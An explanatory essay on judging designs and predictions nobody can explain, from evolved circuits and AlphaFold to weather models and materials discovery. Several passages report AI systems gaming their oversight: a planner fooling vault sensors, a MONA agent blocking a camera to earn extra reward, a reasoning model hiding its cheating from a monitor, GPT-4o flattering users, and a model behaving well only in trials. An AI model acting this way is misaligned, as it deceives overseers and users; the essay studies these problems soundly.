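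### A circuit that worked on one corner of a chip

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes an early case. Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that would output a steady 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for another. He used a chip that software can rewire, and started with 50 random settings for 100 of its cells. A program loaded each setting onto the chip, played it ten half-second tones, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. The program then made 50 new settings by keeping the best one and mixing and randomly changing the better ones. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

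Nobody could say how the circuit worked. Designers normally measure time with a clock or with components that charge slowly, and this circuit had neither. Each cell reacted in less than five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasted at least 200,000 times as long. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected they acted through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic fields.

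The circuit also depended on the temperature and on the hardware it ran on. The chip had stayed within 5 °C of 31 °C during the 5,000 rounds, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the output flickered for one of the tones. The score fell by about 7% when he loaded the same settings onto a different part of the chip, and the circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same type. The tests had selected a circuit suited to one corner of one chip at roughly one temperature, and Thompson could not see this in the scores until he changed the conditions. He planned to score later circuits on about ten chips at once, each at a different temperature.

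A five-second test with tones also reveals little about whether a circuit will still work next month, because an unusual circuit can behave well for a long time and then change abruptly. Later analysis largely removed this worry. Whenever the input is high, the circuit settles into the same fixed state within a tiny fraction of the cycle, so it has almost no way to build up a fault over weeks. The explanation was partial, since the analysis never established how the circuit measures the length of a pulse and simulations could not reproduce its success, but it was enough to answer a question about long-term behavior that no short test could.

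### An antenna in orbit and chips on a bench

In 2006 NASA launched Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites, with an antenna that a similar program had designed. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip. Linden, Hornby and colleagues, who built the program, scored candidate antennas in a simulator, then made and measured the best ones. On a mock-up of the spacecraft, two conventional antennas reached 38% efficiency and two evolved ones reached 93%.

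The team's first antenna met every requirement, but became useless when NASA moved the mission to a lower orbit. The original requirements covered directions between 40 and 80 degrees from the antenna's axis, and the new orbit also needed a signal closer to the axis. The antenna had four identical arms, and this symmetry prevented it from sending a signal straight along the axis. The engineers could not have derived its shape themselves, but they could see from its symmetry that it would fail in the new orbit. They switched to a single arm and evolved a new antenna in less than a month. Measurements in an echo-free chamber confirmed that it met the new requirements, but could not show whether those requirements specified the right radiation pattern for the mission.

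Radio-frequency chips are harder to test in bulk. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that designers usually start from familiar building blocks and adjust them. In 2024 a group led by Kaushik Sengupta at Princeton worked without those blocks. A neural network predicted how a layout would handle radio signals, and an evolutionary algorithm varied the layout until the predictions matched the target. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta said in The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*.

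According to *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, the group manufactured a handful of the designs and found that they worked. In a later article, summarised in Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, Sengupta wrote that prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. These measurements are good evidence about the chips the group tested, but weaker evidence about the next layout. Sengupta told Electronics For You that even small changes in a layout can dramatically affect how it behaves, and SciTechDaily reports that the AI also produces faulty arrangements, which human designers have to correct. Someone who understood why a layout worked could predict which changes were safe, but without that understanding, every new layout has to be measured.

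### Detectors that exist only in a simulator

Gravitational-wave detectors measure tiny distortions of space by comparing laser light sent along different paths. The arms of LIGO, the American detector, are 4 kilometres long, so nobody can build a new design just to see whether it works. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; final version 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari used a program called Urania to search for designs in simulation. It found 50 that beat a planned LIGO upgrade, even after the researchers tuned the upgrade's settings for each comparison. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* reports that the best design would detect signals from neutron stars that have just merged across about 50 times the volume of space the upgrade could observe.

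The researchers worked out the main ideas behind several designs. One, meant to detect signals from exploding stars, uses mirrors of only 10 grams, which the light can push. To check that this mattered, they gave the simulated mirrors infinite mass so that the light could not move them. The signal became about a thousand times weaker. But many of the tricks in the 50 designs are still "completely alien" to the researchers, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

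Two problems the researchers ran into show how a simulated test can mislead. Urania scored each design at 100 frequencies because, with fewer, it found designs with very narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies tested. Such a detector could score well and still be nearly insensitive to everything in between. The second problem was thermal noise, the random motion of the mirror coatings. The researchers had not limited it when they first simplified their chosen designs, and it was unacceptably high, so they raised the shortest allowed light path from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised the designs again.

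They found these two problems because they knew to look for them. The scores still leave out other sources of noise, including alignment errors and the gravitational pull of moving masses nearby. Caltech Experimental Gravity says that adding the missing noise could change which designs are best, and that nobody has built any of them. A tabletop prototype could test the central physics of one design, but not how that design would behave at full size.

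Later work still relies on simulators. *ADAPT for Science* (2026), which uses a team of AI agents to design the same kind of detector, also scores designs at 100 frequencies between 20 and 5,000 hertz. The spacing widens as the frequency rises, and near 1,000 hertz neighbouring test points are more than 50 hertz apart, so a resonance a few hertz wide could fall between two points and go unnoticed. Scoring the finished design at frequencies the search never used takes little compute and can catch this, but it can't reveal types of noise that the simulator leaves out.

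### Four conditions for judging by results

Thompson could learn a lot from testing because of four features of his task. The result was *observable*, since he could watch the output on an oscilloscope. It was *prompt*, since one test took about five seconds, which allowed some 250,000 tests in a few weeks. It was *attributable* to the circuit, at least after he had moved the circuit around the chip to find out how much the silicon contributed. And it was *reversible*, since a bad circuit wasted five seconds but no setting could damage the chip.

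Chess and Go have all four features, which helps to explain why AlphaZero could become superhuman by playing against itself. Nobody had to understand its moves for the results to correct them. Many decisions people would like to leave to a capable machine are less convenient:

| Condition | Tone-detecting circuit | Investment strategy | Pension reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | yes, on an oscilloscope | yes, if the assets have market prices | partly; incomes are easier to measure than hardship |
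| Prompt | seconds | years or decades | decades |
| Attributable | yes, after tests on other chips | only over a very long record | weakly, without a comparison group |
| Reversible | yes | future trades, but not past losses | the law, but not the years people failed to save |

The investor sees profits every day but can't easily tell skill from luck. Suppose an AI model's strategy beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and the yearly margin has a standard deviation of 10 points. After n years, the average margin has a standard error of 10/√n points, so it takes 100 years for the true 2-point advantage to be twice the standard error. The investor can tell much sooner if a strategy makes thousands of independent trades a year, so unexplained models are better suited to this kind of trading than to making a few large bets.

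A strategy that loses money in the long run can also show a profit for years. Suppose a strategy earns half a per cent in a normal month and loses 60% in a crash that comes about once every ten years. Over a typical ten years with one crash, the investor ends up with about 72% of the original money. Yet the chance of going three years without a crash is roughly three in four. The investor can limit the damage by risking only a small part of the money, but this doesn't reveal the flaw any sooner.

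The pension reform is harder to judge by its results because there is only one country to observe. If retired people are poorer in 30 years, the cause may be the reform, wages, house prices or a war. A government can better isolate the reform's effect by applying it only to people born after a certain date, then comparing those born just before that date with those born just after. The comparison still takes decades. If it shows that the reform was a mistake, later governments can learn from it, but it will be too late for the people affected to save more.

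### The diamond in the vault

The first condition can appear to hold when it doesn't. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond and is so complex that only an AI system can operate it. One model predicts what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions. A planning program then picks the actions whose predicted video looks best to a person, such as video of the diamond safely on its stand.

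Some actions protect the diamond, while others let a thief take it and leave a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera. The two videos are identical, so the owner rewards both equally. The owner can add more cameras, or a scale under the stand, and this will expose simple tricks. But the planner then searches for actions that also produce the right readings on the new sensors, and those include more elaborate tricks.

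This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose one in 1,000 possible plans really protects the diamond, and one in 10,000 only makes the sensors show that it is safe. About one in 11 plans that look successful is then a fake. If the thieves get better, so that only one plan in a million works but fakes are as common as before, about 100 of every 101 plans that look successful are fakes. Measurements are therefore less trustworthy for difficult tasks, which are the ones people most want to give to a machine that is better than they are. Real examples include Urania's resonances at the test frequencies and the useless circuits that copied Thompson's input straight to the output. The circuits scored above zero because of small errors in the measuring equipment, and the program got stuck on them until Thompson adjusted the score.

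To predict the video accurately, the model may need to represent the fact that the diamond has gone. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore ask whether people could train a second part of the system, the *reporter*, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward it for right answers in cases where they know the truth. The trouble is that at least two kinds of reporter give those answers. One, the *direct translator*, reports what the model represents about the diamond. The other, the *human simulator*, works out what a person watching the video would believe, and reports that:

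| What happened | Person watching | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is on its stand | there | there | there |
| The diamond is visibly missing | gone | gone | gone |
| A screen hides the theft | there | gone | there |

Training can use only the first two rows, because people who could label the third correctly would not need the reporter. The two reporters agree on both rows, so training gives no reason to prefer the honest translator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider several ways to favour the translator, such as penalising complicated reporters, and for each they describe a case in which it could fail. For example, if the model represents the world very differently from the way people do, translating could be more complicated than simulating a person.

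The owner will find out eventually, when they try to sell the diamond, which is a reason to keep some checks that the planner never sees and that come long after the plan. This works for diamonds because a jeweller can examine one without relying on the vault's sensors. A later check is less useful if it depends on the same sensors, or if a wrong answer causes harm before anyone checks.

### Supervising the process instead

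*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (Stuhlmüller and Byun, 2022) proposes rewarding an AI system for how it works instead of how things turn out. If a person approves each step because it makes sense, the system gains nothing from a step that only serves to fool a camera later. The person also doesn't have to wait for the outcome, which makes the approach attractive for something like the pension reform.

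In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues found that rewarding right answers produced about as many right answers as rewarding right steps, but left more mistakes in the reasoning. With feedback on steps, 3.4% of the solutions with correct answers had faulty reasoning, compared with 14.0% in the best earlier result. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues trained one model to judge each step and another to judge only final answers, then used each to choose among many solutions to harder problems. The model that judged steps picked a correct solution 78.2% of the time, and the model that judged final answers did so 72.4% of the time. People could follow the steps in both studies, so the experiments don't show what happens when they can't.

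Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in a situation much like the vault. In *MONA*, an agent pushes boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers want it to push in only one box, and the camera is there to stop it after that. An agent trained on the total reward learned to block the camera's view with a box and then push in more. A second agent was trained only on each action's immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of whether the action was a good idea. It did not learn to block the camera. The overseer did not need to recognise that blocking the camera was a trick, because it led to extra reward only several moves later, and the agent got no credit for that later reward.

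One objection is that an overseer can approve only what they can judge. The commentators who saw AlphaGo's move 37 took it for a mistake, so an AlphaGo trained only on their approval would probably not have played it. A sensible engineer approving each round of Thompson's program would also have stopped it before it succeeded. After 1,100 rounds, the best circuit responded neatly to one of the tones. By round 1,400, very strange-looking waveforms had replaced that response, and Thompson writes that those at round 2,550 would seem "utterly absurd to a digital designer". MONA gives up some ability in the same way, since an agent can't learn a plan from its results if the overseer doesn't see the plan's value in advance.

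A system's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another's reasoning on programming tasks. The monitor caught a lot of cheating, because the working model often wrote that it was going to cheat. When the researchers penalised the working model for writing this, it eventually stopped doing so but kept cheating. Supervising a model's written reasoning can therefore hide how it actually produces its answers.

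Process supervision is therefore a good choice when people can judge the steps and the outcome is slow or irreversible. It is a poor choice when the answer's value comes from steps that people would reject. Even then, people can usually supervise how the search is set up. Krenn and colleagues could not have specified which arrangement of mirrors Urania should try next, but they chose the test frequencies, the limits on laser power and the shortest light path. The NASA team ruled out branching antennas because it had trouble making them accurately enough. Someone who can't follow a design can still ask what the producer was maximising, what it was allowed to vary, and what the score left out.

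### What small trials can show

When using an output fully at once could do too much harm, people can expand its use in stages. NASA's engineers went from a simulator to a chamber, then to a mock-up, and then to space, and each stage added new conditions. A company might release software to 1% of its customers, then 10%, then everyone. This limits how many people are harmed before a fault is found, though it doesn't make their losses reversible.

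Releasing an output in stages can limit the damage if it is faulty. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers could not download the correction, and people had to repair them by hand. A small trial would have been ideal for catching this fault, because it was common, immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to 1% of those computers, about 85,000 would have crashed, and anyone watching them would have known within minutes to stop the release.

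Trials can easily miss rare harms. If an output seriously harms one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. Releasing the output to ten million people would harm about 1,000 of them. The trial would need about 30,000 users for a 95% chance of including at least one case, and somebody would still have to recognise that the output had caused the harm.

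Other harms do not exist on a small scale. Suppose a navigation app finds a side road that takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars using it, while the main road always takes 30. In a trial with 100 drivers, the side road takes 21 minutes and everyone saves nine. If the app then sends 2,000 drivers that way, the trip takes 40 minutes, ten more than on the main road. Following the 100 drivers for longer would not reveal this. A second trial with 500 drivers would reveal the trend, because the trip would take 25 minutes, but it would not help if the road instead flowed freely up to 1,500 cars and then jammed.

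Economists have used trials of different sizes to look for effects like this. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied a French programme that helped young graduates find jobs. They randomly assigned each area a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help, from none to all. After eight months, people offered help were more likely to have a stable job, but part of this gain came at the expense of competing job seekers who weren't offered it. In a small trial that only compared the two groups, each displaced worker would have counted as evidence that the programme worked. Small trials of an investment strategy have the same problem, because a £10,000 order hardly affects a share's price but a £10 billion order certainly does.

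Delayed harm is harder to deal with. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it, a difference that became apparent after about 18 months of use. If such a drug were released in four one-month stages, everyone would be using it more than a year before the first group reached 18 months. Longer stages would catch the harm but would also keep a useful drug from most patients for years, and nobody knows in advance how long is long enough. If people understand how a drug works, they may have some idea which delayed effects to look for. With an unexplained output, they have much less information for choosing how long to wait.

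A large enough trial can still measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the release, says that the automatic tests looked good and that users in a small trial seemed to like the update, though a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. After the full release, many users found that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. More trial users would probably have made little difference, because people often enjoy flattery and the trial counted their enjoyment as success. The expert testers' concern was vague, but it did not depend on whether users liked the answers.

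Staged release also assumes that the system behaves the same way at every stage. Antennas do, but an AI model that can recognise a small trial might behave well only until its users depend on it. Its good behaviour in the trial would then be very weak evidence of how it would behave after a full release. Testers can make the trial harder to recognise by using real work and leaving out anything that marks it as a test. They can also keep some limits in place after the trial, such as a daily cap that stops the model from moving more money than its owner can afford to lose.

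## When do scientists accept predictions nobody can explain?

Scientists can often test a model's prediction by comparing it with measurements, which is called *validation*. For example, researchers have run a blind test of protein structure prediction every two years since 1994.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, usually within minutes or hours. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other species. Two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch, because a change in one has to make up for a change in the other. People understand this principle, but nobody can follow how the network's tens of millions of learned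 numbers turn such hints into a position for every atom.

### A blind test every two years

The test is called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). As *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* explains, laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet made public. The organisers release only the sequences, research groups send in predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental results. Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on published structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* warns that even careful tests like these can bias predictions towards the known answers.

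CASP's main score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 ångströms apart. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100. Many of its predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments.

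This was strong evidence, since nobody could have fitted the model to answers that were not yet public. But the targets were all proteins that laboratories had chosen to study and had managed to measure, so proteins with a stable shape were overrepresented.

### How far to trust a confidence score

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how accurately it has placed that part of the chain. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared these scores with X-ray experiments on proteins whose structures had become public after AlphaFold's training. For reference, they also measured how much an experimental structure changes when the same protein forms a different kind of crystal:

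| AlphaFold's confidence | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two experiments, different crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

AlphaFold's confidence scores are informative, since its errors grow as confidence falls. But even in the top confidence band, it misplaced one amino acid in ten by more than the length of a chemical bond. Whether that matters depends on the use. An error of 1 Å hardly affects a comparison between distantly related proteins, but it can spoil a prediction of how a drug fits into a pocket in a protein.

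Drugs often depend on a protein's side chains, the groups of atoms that stick out from its main chain. Terwilliger and colleagues found that at least 7% of AlphaFold's moderately or highly confident side chains clearly conflicted with the experimental data, compared with 2% between pairs of crystals. The rate was also 7% among the 733 amino acids that the original publications had singled out for discussion, so errors occurred in important places too.

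The proteins in the sample were also easier to predict than the average human protein. AlphaFold's confidence was above 90 for 86% of their amino acids, but for only 36% of those in human proteins as a whole.

A raw confidence score is easier to use once someone has worked out how often predictions with that score are right. *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality* (Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga, 2026) does this for the places where two proteins meet. It converts the score into the probability that a prediction meets a set standard, using a curve that never falls as the score rises. Even if 80% of past predictions with some score were right, that figure is much less reliable for a protein unlike any in those past cases.

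### What the models get wrong

AlphaFold's successors have improved more slowly since 2022, and *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, an overview of the 2024 contest, concludes that progress seems to have stalled. Predictions for single proteins were still successful. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that even the leading groups predicted only slightly more than half of the multi-protein complexes to high accuracy. Antibodies bound to their targets were especially hard to predict, probably because an antibody and its target share no evolutionary history for the network to use. Predictions for RNA were mostly poor unless a similar structure was already known.

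Some of this may have changed in 2026. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gives success rates of 67% to 76% for three new models on antibody complexes, compared with 47.9% for AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio sells access to such models, and it used a benchmark of known structures, which is weaker evidence than a blind test. *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* (毛 and 杨, 2026) reports that a Chinese team came first in several categories of the 2026 CASP contest, including immune complexes. First place doesn't show how closely the team's predictions matched the experiments.

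Other tests suggest that the models rely partly on remembered structures. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, researchers took a protein that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced every amino acid in the binding site with glycine, the smallest one. This removed the main attractions that hold ATP in place, but four models, including AlphaFold 3, still predicted that ATP would bind there in much the same way.

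Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026), in *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, mutated 200 proteins, choosing mutations expected to be as disruptive as possible. Even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence was still above the usual threshold for a reliable prediction. These predictions may be correct, since nobody made the altered proteins and measured them, and natural proteins that differ this much often share a fold. The evidence of error is stronger for *fold-switching* proteins, which can take more than one shape. Feldman and colleagues mutated 15 of these at places known from experiments to trigger the switch, and the predictions barely changed.

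Feldman and colleagues also found that AlphaFold 3's confidence score identified its most accurate structure at most 35% of the time. This seems to contradict CASP (2026), whose organisers call the estimates that come with a model "consistently reliable", but both can be right if the score usually picks a structure nearly as good as the best. In the 2024 contest, using AlphaFold 2's own scores to choose among about 8,000 predictions for each protein typically gave one only about 0.02 worse than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such a score works well for choosing a good structure, but it may not show whether a mutation has ruined the protein.

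A large test with unpublished drug molecules had similarly mixed results. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) compared predictions with measurements of how hundreds of molecules bind to a coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of them within 2 Å of the measured position, compared with 40% for a traditional docking program, and it did no worse on molecules unlike those in its training data. However, in 20 cases the molecule made a large loop of the protein swing open, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. The protein was also not new to the models, since up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were in public databases before training ended.

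### Weather forecasts, scored every day

Weather forecasts can be tested every day. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running a machine-learned model, AIFS, as part of its regular service. AIFS learned from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, whereas the centre's older model calculates this from equations of physics. The centre runs both models, so it can check their forecasts against the same weather. It reported that AIFS was better on many measures, by up to 20%, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast.

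Daily scores are hard to dispute, but they depend on the measure chosen. Suppose a storm will drop 20 millimetres of rain on one of two valleys, and nobody can tell which. A forecast of 20 millimetres for one valley and none for the other is either exactly right or wrong by 20 in both, so its squared errors total 0 or 800, an average of 400. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each valley is always wrong by 10 in both, for a total of 200. It scores better on average even though it describes weather that can't happen. Models trained on squared error, including the first operational version of AIFS, therefore tend to blur the details. In July 2025 the centre added a version that produces many different forecasts, so that some can put the storm in one valley and some in the other.

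Everyday scores are also a poor guide to how well a model predicts rare events. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues removed the strongest cyclones from a weather model's training data, then tested it on some of the most violent ones. The model predicted storms that were too weak. It did much better when the training data included strong cyclones from another ocean, so it could apply what it had learned to a new place but had trouble with strengths missing from its training data. A forecaster who looked only at the average daily score would have missed this weakness, which matters because people rely on forecasts most when the weather is extreme.

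### Screening for drugs

Drug researchers use models to decide which molecules to test in the laboratory. Even an accurate model will mostly suggest failures if good candidates are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 molecules are active against some bacterium. A model flags 90% of the active ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 90 | 10 | 100 |
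| Inactive | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flagged molecules, about 15%, are active. A laboratory test then separates the active molecules from the rest. Even if the test wrongly passed one inactive molecule in 100, about 95 molecules would pass, and 90 of them would be active. Testing all 10,000 molecules the same way would pass 100 active and 99 inactive molecules, so using the model first makes the laboratory's results more trustworthy as well as cheaper.

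But researchers who test only flagged molecules can't tell how many active ones the model missed. Suppose a second model flags 195 molecules, of which 30 are active. Its success rate in the laboratory is also 15%, but it missed 70 of the 100 active molecules, while the first model missed ten. To detect this difference, researchers have to test molecules that the models rejected, which takes a lot of work when few of those are active. A random sample of 585 of the first model's rejects would have only about a 47% chance of including any of the ten it missed.

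Researchers discovered the antibiotic halicin by testing a neural network's predictions, which they could do without knowing why the network had made them. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained the network on 2,335 molecules whose effect on the bacterium *E. coli* they had measured. They applied it to about 6,000 molecules that other researchers had developed as drugs, then tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules that were not in the training set. Of these, 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. One, which they named halicin, had once been studied as a treatment for diabetes. It cured infections in mice, and further experiments indicated that it kills bacteria by disrupting the difference in acidity across their membranes.

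Stokes and colleagues also tested 63 of the lowest-ranked molecules and found that two were active, about 3% of a very small sample. If the same share of the thousands of untested molecules ranked in between were active, more than a hundred active molecules would have fallen outside the top 99.

Kim and colleagues used data from three larger searches, each of which had tested between 500 and 1,500 molecules across a range of ranks. That gave them enough results to check whether AlphaFold 3 could have distinguished the active molecules from the inactive ones. Its confidence scores distinguished them less well than the scores of the docking program that had proposed the molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts where a molecule sits on a protein, and it produces a position even for a molecule that doesn't bind.

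### New materials that may not be new

Researchers have disagreed about whether laboratory work confirmed predictions of new materials at all. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GNoME, a system that proposed 2.2 million new crystals. They singled out about 380,000 as the most stable, meaning that these crystals would not break down into other known compounds, according to standard physics calculations. Other researchers had independently made 736 of the proposed crystals. This is evidence for those 736, but it doesn't give a success rate, because chemists choose materials that interest them and that they know how to make.

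In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined GNoME's list of predicted compounds and found little evidence of any that were new, believable and useful. Many of the listed compounds were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. GNoME's calculations also gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in many real crystals similar elements share positions at random.

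That last problem also affected the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated powders, then recorded how the products scattered X-rays. Software identified the products from the scattering patterns.

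In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) checked the patterns by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought that about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which two elements share positions at random. The predicted compounds had those elements in a regular order, which would usually produce extra peaks in the pattern, but the software had accepted matches without those peaks. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, conceded that people could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do.

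The A-Lab made real powders, so this was a physical test. Its weak point was identifying the powders, which the researchers had also left to a program. Halicin was easier to check because anyone can see whether bacteria have stopped growing.

### Does opacity matter if the model only makes suggestions?

A process is *epistemically opaque* if the people who use it can't know or follow the steps that matter to its result. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Eamon Duede (2022) argues that opacity does no harm when scientists use a model to decide what to investigate (the *context of discovery*), but becomes a problem when they present the model's output itself as a finding (the *context of justification*).

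His first example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and a number called its signature, which comes from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They found which three measurements mattered most and used them to form a conjecture. The conjecture was false in some cases, so they revised it and proved the new version. The proof doesn't use the network, and its validity doesn't depend on how they arrived at the conjecture.

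Duede's second example is a neural network that predicts where aftershocks will follow an earthquake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking of the places at risk, the best existing theory scored 0.583 and the network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's predictions with known physical quantities and found three that accounted for nearly all of the predictions. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo showed that a formula with just two adjustable numbers could match the network's score. This fits Duede's argument well, since the network's lasting contribution was to show that a better forecast was possible.

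Crystallographers can use AlphaFold in the same way. An X-ray experiment records how bright the scattered rays are but loses information about their timing, which researchers often recover by starting from an approximate structure. According to *AlphaFold two years on*, AlphaFold's predictions have worked for this even when no known structure was similar enough. A bad starting structure usually fails to fit the data, and the finished electron density map can reveal errors in a good one. Drug searches have a similar safeguard, because laboratories can test the candidate molecules directly. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies that did this, in which predicted structures led to about as many good molecules as experimental structures did.

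Duede, however, names protein folding as a case where opacity does make predictions harder to justify. Researchers have AlphaFold predictions for about 200 million proteins and will never measure most of them. A biologist who uses one of these structures in place of an experiment can judge it only by the model's record and its confidence score. Duede doubts that a record of accurate predictions is enough by the standards of most sciences.

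That seems too strict for ordinary proteins. Scientists rely on thermometers because someone has checked them against other thermometers. Terwilliger and colleagues' error rates provide a similar check on AlphaFold, so a biologist can reasonably report a predicted structure with those rates attached. AlphaFold's opacity is a bigger problem when a protein differs from those tested, as with the altered binding site, because the prediction can still look normal and nobody can inspect the reasoning to see that it no longer applies. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating predictions as hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment, especially where a protein interacts with something the prediction left out.

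Suggestions can also affect what scientists believe without anyone noticing. A company that tests the 585 flagged molecules has independent evidence about each of them. If it finds nothing useful and concludes that the whole collection is useless, it is relying on the model's predictions about the other 9,415. Those predictions need justification, even though the company used the model only to choose what to test.

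A discovery from September 2026 shows how much a suggestion can leave open. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude agents searched DNA databases with only high-level direction from scientists. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA.

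Anyone with the DNA sequence can confirm that the repeats are there, regardless of how the agent noticed them. Finding out what the system does in a cell takes experiments, and nobody yet knew the answer when Anthropic announced the discovery. Similarly, when Japanese researchers described the repeats now known as CRISPR in 1987, they didn't know what the repeats did. It took another 20 years for an experiment to show that they help bacteria resist viruses.

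## Why do engineers and scientists trust simulations too large to follow?

Long before neural networks like AlphaFold, scientists relied on computer simulations that could involve far more arithmetic than anyone could check. A simulation starts from equations that describe how something behaves, such as the air around a wing, and works out step by step what they imply. Hoagland, testifying to a US Senate committee on nuclear weapons, gave the peak speed of the computer El Capitan as 2.79 quintillion calculations per second. At one calculation per second, a person would need about 88 billion years to check one second of its work.

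The philosopher Paul Humphreys introduced the term *epistemic opacity* in 2004 with such cases in mind. He called a process *essentially* opaque to people if no human could ever know every step that bears on whether to believe its result. A long run on El Capitan is essentially opaque to every human, whereas a calculation that would take a week by hand stops being opaque once somebody works through it. Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss objected in 2009 that simulations raise hardly any philosophical questions that older kinds of modelling did not. Humphreys replied that opacity is new, because people have to accept results without being able to work through them. Engineers had already developed practical ways to cope with this.

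### Two questions about a falling skydiver

Engineers ask whether the computer solved the equations correctly, which they call *verification*, and whether those are the right equations for the intended use, which is part of *validation*. A program can pass either test and fail the other.

Suppose a program calculates how far a skydiver falls in ten seconds, ignoring air resistance. It divides the time into short steps. In each step it moves the skydiver at the current speed, then increases the speed by 9.8 metres per second for every second that has passed. The exact answer, from the school formula ½ × 9.8 × 10², is 490 metres:

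| Length of step | Calculated distance | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 441 m | 49 m |
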